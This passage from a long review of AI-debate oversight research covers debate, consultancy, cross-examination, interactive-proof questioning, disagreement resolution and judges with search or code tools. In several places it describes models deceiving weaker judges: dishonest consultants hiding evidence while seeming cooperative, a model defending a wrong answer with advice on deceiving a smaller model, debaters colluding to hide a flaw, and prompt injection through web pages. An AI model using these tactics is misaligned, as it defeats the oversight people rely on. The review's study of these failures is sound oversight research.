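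I think the objection is right about what the results can support. They show that a second opinion from a stronger model helps a weaker one mark solutions, at least when that opinion is usually sincere. The open debates of Kenton and colleagues suggest what changes when the opponent must disagree, even with good answers. Their judges noticed a wrong choice much more often than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones.

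*The choice of problems.* In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blame faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge agreed, and the programs failed the test. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Faulty tests are a plausible explanation, but Elasky and colleagues report no debates on the repaired set.

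### Does a judge need a minimum level of ability?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell suggested that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments it could not have come up with and correct its biases when a debater points them out. A biased or careless judge rewards debaters for exploiting its weaknesses, so its errors grow. If so, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell called this "only intuition" and warned that the threshold might vary by question, or that there might be a wide region between success and failure.

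Elasky and colleagues describe their results as evidence of such a threshold. The three programming judges fit this idea. The one that could solve 65% of the problems itself gained from debate, and those that could solve 59% and 52% did not. But Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, and it gained 14 points. So a judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. It may need something closer to the ability to test a specific objection, which is much easier for a grid with five worked examples than for a program the judge has to trace without running it.

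The gpt-oss result also has an explanation that doesn't involve a threshold. That judge marked programs more accurately on its own than the larger Qwen judge did, so it may have gained nothing because its critic was no better than it was. A judge as good as the debaters has little to learn from them, so there seems to be an upper as well as a lower limit on the ability of judges who benefit.

A direct test would keep the debaters the same and vary the judge. Kenton and colleagues came closest, with four judges. Debate hurt the weakest and the strongest, and helped one of the two in between, GPT-3.5. A middle range of ability where debate helps would explain this pattern better than a single threshold would, but the improvement for GPT-3.5 was only just significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers made many comparisons.

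Neither experiment tests the more worrying half of the claim, that debate amplifies a weak judge's errors. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate and lost almost nothing, but its debaters had not been trained with it as the judge, so they could not have learned which misleading arguments it would accept.

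## Judges who question the debaters or have the dispute narrowed

In the debate about sealing off a disc, Bob attacked the wrong part of Alice's program, and the judge could not ask whether fewer points would do. Asking might have corrected the mistake. Some protocols let the judge ask questions. Another has the two systems work on their disagreement until only a small point, or nothing, is left for the judge to decide. Neither design needs an outside source, so the judge still depends on what the systems choose to tell it.

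### What a question can bring out

Michael and colleagues published a debate about a spy story in which the judge's questions seem to have helped. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold guns to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, while the dishonest debater argued that he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening speeches, the judge thought the wrong answer was 70% likely.

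The judge asked the honest debater how the Cubans had ended up under arrest, and twice asked the dishonest debater for the whole conversation about the sale. The honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater complied by quoting a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice, which fits the honest debater's account. The judge then gave the right answer a 99% probability, explaining that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater hadn't contested it.

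Questions can also commit a debater to a claim. If the judge asks Bob whether his two weeks include the post and he says yes, Alice can attack that claim, even if she had never thought about the post. But the judge will only ask if they suspect that Bob left something out.

A judge can't learn a fact by questioning the debaters if both prefer to withhold it. If the judge asks whether anything would stop the traveller from going away at all, Alice and Bob both do best by not mentioning the cancelled leave. If both opponents answer no, their agreement may even reassure the judge, much as the students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment trusted advisers who agreed.

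Judges facing a single consultant have a harder job, because nobody else will correct a false reply. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants worked out some tactics for judges. A judge could argue for the other answer and see how the consultant responded, ask for the lines around a quotation, or request passages by position, including random ones from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Dishonest consultants could answer requests for opposing evidence by saying that the story contained none, and they learned to seem cooperative while doing so.

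This judge comes closest to investigating by requesting random passages, but this reveals the story very slowly. A consultant could quote up to 500 characters per round from stories averaging 27,700, or at most 1.8% of the text. In four rounds, the average length of a human consultancy, the judge would have about a 7% chance of seeing any particular line.

### The measured effect of asking

Michael and colleagues let judges comment in every round because their pilot debates had gone badly without judges' comments. Debaters weren't sure which points they had already answered, judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and honest debaters agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. These were impressions from the pilot, and the main experiment didn't compare debates with and without judges' comments.

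Khan and colleagues ran that comparison with human judges, who were equally accurate with and without questions. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The two findings may be compatible. In the pilots, the debaters decided when to stop, so hearing that the judge was still unconvinced could keep a debate going. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, which removed that benefit. Their debaters also had only 150 words per round, so answering the judge took space from the argument. The most common fault in their debates was that the honest side chose poor quotations, which a judge who hasn't read the story can't easily correct.

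Elasky and colleagues let judges ask questions in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B. They found no significant effect on accuracy, though they give no figures, and left questions out of their main study. Their judges already had the whole problem and the proposed solution, so questions could elicit explanations but not hidden evidence. The result is therefore weak evidence that the lack of benefit from questions extends to cases where the judge has less skill than the debaters, not just less information.

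None of this measures what questions add to a consultancy, because the consultancies in both story experiments included them. But Michael and colleagues' scoring suggests that questioning a skilled consultant was a poor use of time. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Stopping at once with a 50/50 guess scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, largely because the scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily. A judge who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3.

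Questioning worked better when the consultant was bad at defending wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. When judges asked about the other answer or requested a summary of the whole story, GPT-4's replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. Human consultants were much better at defending wrong answers, and a model with practice at persuading judges would presumably be closer to them than to GPT-4.

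### Leaving the questions to the opponent

In the 2019 debates about physics puzzles, the judges could also talk to the debaters, and the debates still failed. Barnes and colleagues then introduced cross-examination, in which a debater, rather than the judge, questions saved copies of the opponent. The debater knows the subject and can see where an argument is weak.

Suppose Bob has said only that expedited service "takes two weeks", which could mean the passport office's processing time or the entire wait, including the post. If Alice asks him late in the debate which he meant, he can pick whichever meaning suits him by then. A copy of Bob saved when he made the statement can't tailor its answer to the later arguments, because it has no record of them.

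One copy could still make a lucky choice, so the rules allow Alice to ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and to show the judge whichever answer she likes. The copies can't communicate, so if Bob never settled on a meaning and each copy picks one of the two at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. If they agree because Bob had a fixed meaning, Alice knows what it is and can attack it.

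The judge needs no knowledge of passports to notice that two copies of Bob contradict each other. Cross-examination also takes none of the judge's time, because it happens outside the main debate and only the selected exchange goes into the transcript. The extra theoretical power also comes from the copies' independence. Separate copies that must answer consistently behave as if Bob had written down an enormous argument in advance, though nobody has to write or read all of it.

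Showing the judge the worst of ten answers can hurt an honest debater. One who misreads a question 5% of the time has a 40% chance of misreading it at least once in ten attempts, but a liar who has prepared a consistent story will get through cross-examination.

The opponent also asks only what might help it win, so Alice has no reason to ask Bob about the cancelled leave. A judge might ask about it, but it knows much less about what to ask and can't tell whether the reply is true.

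### When an answer counts as evidence

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, works out when questioning a single model can justify believing it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model has drawn up and described as free of conflicts. The organiser notices that a speaker called Lee appears twice and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model has to point to the two entries, which run from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 10:15 to 10:45. They overlap, so the model's claim is false.

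Finding no conflict is harder to interpret, because the organiser may have asked about the wrong sessions. The protocol therefore counts an answer as evidence only if the organiser uses it in a check that would expose a false claim with some known probability, whatever the model replies. Requests for clarification may help the organiser choose the next check, but they count for nothing. A review goes like this:

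1. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet.
2. In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. One failed check ends the review with a rejection.
4. Enough passed checks lead to acceptance. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, the claim is rejected by default.

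Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organiser multiplies these bounds across rounds and accepts the claim once the product falls to the chosen error rate. The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most that rate, even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation.

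For a true claim, the guarantee also requires the model to give usable answers. The chance that the claim is accepted is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and that the person checks correctly. Extra rounds help protect against accepting a false claim, but they also add opportunities for a true claim to be rejected.

If the list has 100 items and one conflict, and the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, a false schedule can pass each round with probability 0.991. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes 332 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 comparisons and miss the conflict 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. The guaranteed probability that a true schedule passes all 332 rounds would also be practically zero, since it is 0.9 multiplied by itself that many times.

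Small checks work better when each one tests the whole claim. To test a claimed product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's calculation, five such checks leave a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong product, compared with 6.2% for someone who does the full multiplication once with the same total effort. But the figures for human error are assumptions, and halving the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication lowers its error rate to 3.4%.

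In both examples, the person compares the model's answers with something the model can't change: the original records or the numbers in the matrices. A transcript-only judge can do this for a self-contained calculation, but not for a story it hasn't read or a passport page it can't open. In those cases, the judge can only ask for clarification.

The paper also reports simulations in which one model questions another, though without the prescribed checks. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 67% of its correct first answers unchanged, but only 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects, Haiku no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, accepting 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The pair of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on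 the same test, with 73% of correct answers accepted and 37% of wrong ones.

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time, or 9% when Sonnet also had advice on deceiving a smaller model. Haiku accepted sincere mistakes more often, perhaps because they occur on questions that are difficult for both models.

### Letting the systems resolve the disagreement

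In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues borrow from human mediation. They ask two systems to find the truth together and allow them to change sides. The systems try to reach agreement or to isolate the *crux*, which is the premise, inference or smaller question their disagreement depends on.

One of their examples is a puzzle that asks how to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and what the correct intermediate result is. GPT-4o answers 6, relying on 3 × 7 + 3. Claude Sonnet 4 answers 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether each calculation uses all four numbers. A judge who could not have solved the puzzle can still count the numbers and see that GPT-4o used only three.

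The protocol has four steps:

1. Two systems, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and decides who has the better argument on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and states its confidence. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
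4. The judge reads both final positions and gives a verdict. It may overrule the consultants even when they agree.

The researchers tested this on 620 questions from three sets of expert-level problems: GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at first. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, after debates in which neither side could change its answer, and after double consultancy, in which each consultant wrote five rounds of argument without contact with the other.

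| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. But debate did no better here than choosing between the two answers at random. Resolution beat double consultancy, in which the judge sees two independent arguments, by an average of 5.1 points, and all of that gain came from one pair of consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude, resolution did worse than double consultancy.

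The stronger consultant in each pair was right almost twice as often as the other, so resolution might have beaten debate just by favoring the stronger consultant's answers. To test this, Jiang and colleagues discarded questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, so the imbalance doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage depended on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, resolution led by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, while the two stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

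### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier, but the protocol rarely gave it a crux to check. GPT-4o-mini judged 619 completed cases. The consultants had agreed on an answer in 607 of them, and the judge accepted that answer in all but two. Only the other 12 cases left it a disagreement to settle.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the consultants agree on the right answer. They often didn't, even though one of them had started with it. In at least 215 of GPT-4o-mini's 229 wrong verdicts, both consultants must have endorsed the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

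The traps were worst for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude's first answer was right on 63.6% of those questions, but after the discussion the judges were right on about 38%. With double consultancy, which kept Claude's original argument in view, the judges were right on about 57%. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, often abandoning a correct one, and Claude changed its answer in 46%.

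The consultants often reported high confidence when they were wrong, so their stated confidence gave little warning of errors. This also weakens the theoretical case for the protocol. Jiang and colleagues prove that the consultants agree on the truth at least 1 − 8β of the time, where β is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. The smallest β they measured for any type of move was 0.068. Even if every move had been that well calibrated, the guaranteed minimum would be only 46%.

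The test also excluded every question on which the consultants started with the same wrong answer and so had no disagreement to resolve. Two copies of one model would presumably share more wrong answers than two models from different companies.

Dishonest consultants are a further risk. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and argue that debate is similarly vulnerable if these assumptions fail. But their protocol seems more vulnerable to dishonesty than debate, because a debater gains by exposing a lie, while a consultant gets no reward for resisting one. In the closest test they ran, they told one consultant to flatter the other into agreement, and the judge's accuracy on GPQA barely changed. However, that consultant wasn't defending an answer it knew to be false.

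A more active judge might catch some of these errors by asking what changed a consultant's mind and checking that step. Jiang and colleagues left questions from the judge for future work, partly because the judge's ability seemed to matter little. In Elasky and colleagues' debate about trees, the judge rejected a faulty program that both debaters had endorsed and that GPT-4o-mini would probably have accepted.

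## Judges with their own sources and tools

The judge who overruled both debaters about trees had access to the program. If two debaters are wrong about something outside the debate, such as how long the post takes, the judge needs an independent source or a tool such as a search engine.

In a 2026 experiment, judges who could ask an outside source a few questions did worse than judges who couldn't ask any, even though there seems to be a good reason to provide such a source.

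### The case for independent access

A debate can misinform its judge if the debaters omit a fact, share an error or collude. The argument for giving the judge independent access to information is that a source outside the debaters' control would reveal the omission, error or collusion. Each part of this argument is open to objection.

Omissions are the best documented. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, honest debaters overlooked evidence and dishonest consultants hid it. A supporter of debate can reply that better debaters would overlook less, but that reply applies only to facts that favour one side, and the cancelled leave favoured neither.

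Shared errors are likely when both debaters are copies of one model. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat different roles and had them decide together whether a text supported a claim. Ji tried several versions of their instructions, and on 49 of 120 test items the panel failed under every version. Ji notes that discussion can draw attention to a line that one copy overlooked, but it can't produce a source that none of them received. A judge from the same family of models may also share the debaters' error and therefore not check it.

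Collusion is more speculative. Two debaters that both wanted a flawed program to pass could keep quiet about the flaw. The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if training produces debaters that try to win, and Roger doubted that training would do so.

The last premise, that an outside source would reveal the problem, holds only if the judge thinks of the right question, understands the reply and gives it the right weight. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims with conflicting evidence, and in one condition the judge had to list the evidence on each side before ruling. GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled one way on 27 of these claims, and on 18 of them its own list included evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 ruled one way on 33 claims and had listed evidence against its verdict on 23 of them. In those cases, the judges already had the counter-evidence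 and didn't need better access to sources.

The source can also be wrong, out of date or hostile. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that search tools expose a judge to prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions aimed at the model reading it. A debater who could steer the judge to a chosen page could cheat this way.

Many judges can recognise a decisive fact when they see it and can look up a few things but not everything. Whether a search engine helps them depends on how well they use that limited access. They fall between the two cases in a more general objection to giving judges search tools, which is that a judge who can find the truth alone doesn't need a debate, and one who can't may not benefit from searching.

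### A few questions can be worse than none

The experiment used fictional continents, which kept the judges from knowing the answers in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page about each of three continents, covering its states, political systems, history and unresolved problems. The experimenter then generated 106 questions that required combining several facts from a page. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

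One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the Compact. The Compact learned to smelt iron and eventually made more iron than it had made bronze, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest side argued that the Compact had lost its tin supply and had to develop an inferior substitute at great cost, while the Confederacy kept control of the passes.

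Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question three times, which produced 318 transcripts. Each side made three statements per debate. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a smaller Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The judge could question a separate copy of the larger model, which had the page, but not the debaters.

| Questions allowed | Dishonest side's wins, larger judge | Dishonest side's wins, smaller judge |
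|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made 6 mistakes in 318 debates when it asked no questions, although it knew nothing about the continents. It made 28 with one question and still made 17 with five. The smaller judge also did worst with two questions. It ran out of room for text when it asked many questions, so there is no result for twenty.

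The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them, and found two main kinds of failure.

In the first kind of failure, the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the source answered "no". One judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". According to the text, the Directorate had paid, but nothing in it indicated whether anyone had disputed the penalty, so the source should have answered "not addressed". Its "no" made the honest debater look unreliable. Failures of this kind made up about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

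In the second kind of mistake, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes" from the source, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. In the blockade debate, a judge could make this mistake by confirming that the Confederacy had kept the passes, which doesn't show that the Compact became weaker. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

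The results are less certain than 318 debates would suggest, because the debates cover only 106 questions, with three transcripts each. If the larger judge always got all three transcripts for a question right or all three wrong, its rise from 6 mistakes to 28 would amount to a rise from about two questions to nine, which would be much weaker evidence. The smaller judge made only nine more mistakes with one question than with none, which could easily be chance.

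The perfect score with twenty questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge that made mistakes at the original rate of 1.9% would have about a 48% chance of getting all 39 right. So the result doesn't show that twenty questions are better than none, but it suggests that the harm disappears when the judge can check most of what matters.

The source was also imperfect. The experimenter regards the first kind of failure mainly as a design flaw that a better source might remove. If that kind made up 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes with one question, eliminating it would still leave an error rate of around 4%, about twice the rate without questions. The second kind can occur even when the source is right.

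The rules allowed only checks, so the judge could not ask what else had changed the Compact's trade during the blockade, and the results don't show what effect an investigation would have had. The experiment also had no condition in which the judge simply read the page, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from missing information.

### Why an honest "no" can mislead

Checking a claim can make the judge less accurate even when the source is accurate. Honest debaters sometimes exaggerate or get a detail wrong, so the side with the right answer will also fail some checks.

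Suppose that after reading a debate, a judge favours the right side 80% of the time. It then checks one claim made by the side it favours. If that side is right, the claim comes back "no" 20% of the time. If that side is wrong, the claim comes back "no" 40% of the time. In 100 debates, the results look like this:

| | Source says "yes" | Source says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured side is right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
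| Favoured side is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A judge that switches sides after every "no" keeps its 64 correct verdicts in the "yes" column and corrects 8 wrong ones. But it also reverses 16 correct ones, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 72%.

The judge began with odds of four to one in the favoured side's favour. A "no" was twice as likely when that side was wrong, so it cuts the odds to two to one. The favoured side is still right in 16 of the 24 debates in the "no" column, or 67%, so the judge should keep its verdict but hold it with less confidence. One check could justify a switch only if a "no" were more than four times as likely from the wrong side as from the right one.

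A judge who weighs checks correctly becomes more accurate with more of them, but the gains are slow. If the results are independent, two "no" replies out of two bring the odds to even, and three out of three justify switching. With the best possible rule, three checks raise accuracy from 80% to only 80.6%, five to about 82%, and twenty to about 89%. A judge who switches whenever any check returns "no" becomes less accurate with more checks, and with five it would be right only about 45% of the time.

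A "yes" to an irrelevant claim is simpler to deal with, because it shouldn't affect the judge's decision. The Confederacy kept the passes whichever answer is correct, so confirming that it did can't help the judge choose between the answers. Before asking a question, the judge needs to consider what reply it would expect if the other side were right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a similar test to each reply.

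The theoretical protocols avoid both failures differently. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob chooses the step to check, and the rules make the whole verdict depend on that step. In the experiment with the continents, the judge chose a claim from a long speech, and the speaker could be wrong about that claim but right about the question. Letting the opponent choose the claim might improve the checks if the opponent had to explain why the answer depended on it. The experiment did not test this, and it would not help with a fact that both debaters left out.

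### Judges that search and run code

Outside debate, researchers have built many judges that gather their own evidence. You et al. call such a system an agent-as-a-judge. It retrieves documents, runs tests or makes other targeted checks and uses the results in its verdict, rather than only scoring a fixed set of material. Among 34 tool-using judges they classified, code execution and search were the most common tools.

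Search can greatly help a judge that has to assess many facts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each question and then put errors into one. The judge had to pick the answer without the added errors. The search tool used a model to split each answer into individual facts, rewrite each one so that it made sense alone, and check it against search results. With the tool, the accuracy of a judge based on GPT-4o and given a simple instruction rose from 63% to 81%.

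Search helped much less when the judge had better instructions. A second judge, also based on GPT-4o, had longer instructions that told it to write its own answer before comparing the two it was judging. It scored 78% without search and 80% with it. Better instructions therefore achieved most of what search had achieved for the simpler judge. Findeis and colleagues also tested tools that run code and check arithmetic, and found that tools helped in many cases but not all.

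In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play roles such as critic, scientist and news writer. The copies could search the web before stating whether a claim was true, and saw each other's statements before a final vote. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the F1 score for spotting false claims on two sets of claims.

| Version of the system | BingCheck | FacToolQA |
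|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Without discussion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Without search | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Removing search lowered performance more than removing discussion did. On BingCheck, the full system detected 76% of the false claims, compared with 52% without search. But the two sets contain only 42 and 56 false claims, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Requiring jurors to search didn't reliably improve on letting them decide whether to search. In a comparison using GPT-4o, mandatory search in the first round raised the F1 score for false claims on two of five sets and lowered it on three. Another rule ended the discussion if the jurors agreed in the first round. Ning and colleagues found that this version often failed because the jurors had agreed on a wrong answer and had no later round to correct it.

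Results across a wider range of judges are also mixed. You et al. compared published and reproduced scores on three tests in which a judge must choose the better of two responses. TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that can run code, scored 83.7% on one of these tests, RM-Bench, while the best of three comparison models that reason without tools scored 73.9%. On another, JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best comparison model scored 67.7%. The other judges that make their own checks did worse than all three comparison models on both tests. The models differ in training as well as in tools, so these scores can't isolate the effect of tool access. You et al. add that tests with fixed pairs of responses only partly measure the ability to seek evidence.

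This evidence supports the claim that judges can use tools to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about supervising a stronger system that tries to mislead them. In Findeis and colleagues' test, nobody argued for the flawed answer or chose errors that a web search wouldn't expose. The jurors in MAD-Fact were all trying to reach the truth. A dishonest debater would have reason to rely on claims that are hard to look up, or on true facts that suggest a false conclusion.

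The search tests also favour questions whose answers are already online, where the judge lacks only information. Running code can help more when the judge lacks skill, because a program's output doesn't depend on how well the judge understands the program. In the debate about sealing off a disc, a judge that could run a search over small grids might have found that Alice's formula used too many points, though it would still have had to decide to run the search.

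### Giving the tools to the debaters

Other experiments give tools only to the debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave its debaters reference sources and told them that the judge "may have limited access to evidence".

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) created a gap between debaters and judge by giving a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The debaters argued about 100 school mathematics problems, each with a right answer and an invented wrong one.

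The researchers call their measure of the reward for honesty the *agent score difference*. In the version they used for their results, it equals twice the difference between the probability the judge gives a system's answer when that answer is true and the probability it gives when the answer is false. If the judge would give a true answer a probability of 0.8 and a false answer a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.4.

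| Protocol | Agent score difference | Difference in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate rewarded honesty more than the other protocols did, but only slightly more than having the judge work alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, even though the main difference was that the judge could ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunities to manipulate the judge. The result resembles the continents experiment in one respect, since the judge also did worse there when given more chances to ask questions.

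The scores are weak evidence of the calculator's effect because they are averages across debaters with and without one, and the researchers never gave one to the judge. The wrong answers probably also made the calculator less important. The instructions for writing them called for conceptual errors, such as reversing "more" and "less", because debaters with calculators would easily expose faulty arithmetic. A judge with a calculator could have confirmed every sum in such an answer without noticing that it solved the wrong problem. The researchers propose repeating the test with web search, code execution and formal proof checkers, which would create a larger gap.

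Which source is used can matter more than whether one is used at all. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), Jeong, Choi and colleagues had two debaters work together to check factual claims. One retrieved passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searched the live web. Each revised its search after reading the other's answer. A judge ruled only if they still disagreed after three rounds, and it could read what both had retrieved but not search further.

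When the two debaters used different sources, the system was right 71% of the time, averaged over four sets of 200 claims. It was right 63% of the time when both used Wikipedia or both used web search, and 52% without any tools. The lower accuracy with a shared source supports the worry about shared errors. It also suggests that a judge's own search will add most when it uses a source the debaters don't have, though Jeong and colleagues never tested a judge with such a source.

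A third option is to have someone else collect the evidence. *LabourCrew* (2026) simulates employment law disputes between a lawyer for the worker and a lawyer for the employer. In one version the lawyers can search for themselves, and in the other they may cite only what a separate retrieval system has already placed in a shared file. The restriction sharply reduced unsupported claims and made citations more accurate. But the lawyers can no longer add a document that the retrieval system missed, so the judge depends on the quality of one search. This could be a weakness because, in the economic models of advocacy, a partisan may search harder than someone with no stake in the result.

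### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment on debate as oversight appears to have let the judge search an outside source for evidence that neither side had raised. Judges who could see the material sometimes found something the debaters had missed, as in the grid puzzle that Elasky and colleagues printed, but they had only the material that the experimenters gave them.

Recent studies of debate still rule out wider searches. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a crime story. They share a fixed pool of evidence, may not bring in outside facts, and may not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues told the judge that nobody could run code, search or use a calculator. If the debater Alice relied on an advanced theorem or paper without proving its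 result, the judge had to mark her solution wrong, partly because she might have invented the reference. This rule protects a judge who can't look anything up, but it also rejects correct solutions that use real theorems without proving them.

Some simulated courts give the judge its own sources. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes an earlier system by He and colleagues in which lawyer models argue and the judge retrieves statutes, precedents and papers. In *SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of Indian courts, a judge model looks up legal principles and standards of proof, then instructs the models that decide the case. These judges can find a precedent that neither lawyer cited. But they search for law, not for evidence about the disputed facts, and the systems were built to imitate courts, not to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger and possibly dishonest model.

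The invented continents would be a good basis for the missing experiment, because the researchers control every fact. They could show the same debates to judges with different access:

- the transcript alone;
- five questions about claims made in the debate;
- five questions about anything on the page;
- the whole page.

Comparing the second and third conditions would show what investigation adds to checking. Another group of judges would see no debate but could ask five questions about anything. Comparing this group with the third condition would show whether debaters still help a judge who can investigate.

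Some of the debates would need to fail in known ways. In some, both debaters would receive a copy of the page without the decisive paragraph, which imitates a shared error. In others, both would have the paragraph and instructions not to mention it, which imitates collusion. The rest would be ordinary debates, to measure how often a judge who searches freely changes a right verdict to a wrong one. Some questions should also have two wrong answers, with "neither" as a possible verdict, so that a judge who discovers the equivalent of the cancelled leave can reject both.

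The source would have to answer in sentences, since a yes or no can't tell a judge what else affected the Compact's trade. Longer answers are more likely to contain errors or distract the judge. The experiment would also need many more questions than the original 106. With separate questions for each condition, detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15% would take about 900 questions per condition. Showing every judge the same debates should reduce that number.

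Existing figures give a rough idea of what an investigation would have to achieve. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges were wrong 16% of the time, and the honest side had overlooked something important in 46% of the wrong verdicts examined. This suggests that about 7% of all debates had both a wrong verdict and such an oversight. A judge whose own search corrected half of those verdicts would gain a little under 4 percentage points in accuracy. In the continents experiment, permission to ask two questions lowered each Llama judge's accuracy by 7.5 points.

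## Bias in judges and the use of panels

A judge's own search can only correct verdicts that were wrong because a fact was missing. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study sometimes overlooked a clear argument that was already in front of them. Similarly, a traveller who badly wants to go to Bali can read "2-3 weeks" on the State Department's page and remember two. Opening more pages wouldn't help, because the mistake is in how the traveller weighs information they already have.

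One way to tell these errors apart is to keep the evidence fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. If the verdict changes, a missing fact can't be the reason.

### The same evidence in a different style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for picking the culprit.

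The researchers produced a plain debate for each of four stories, then 64 altered versions that changed how one side presented its case, for instance its length or vocabulary. Half favoured the side accusing the culprit and half the other side.

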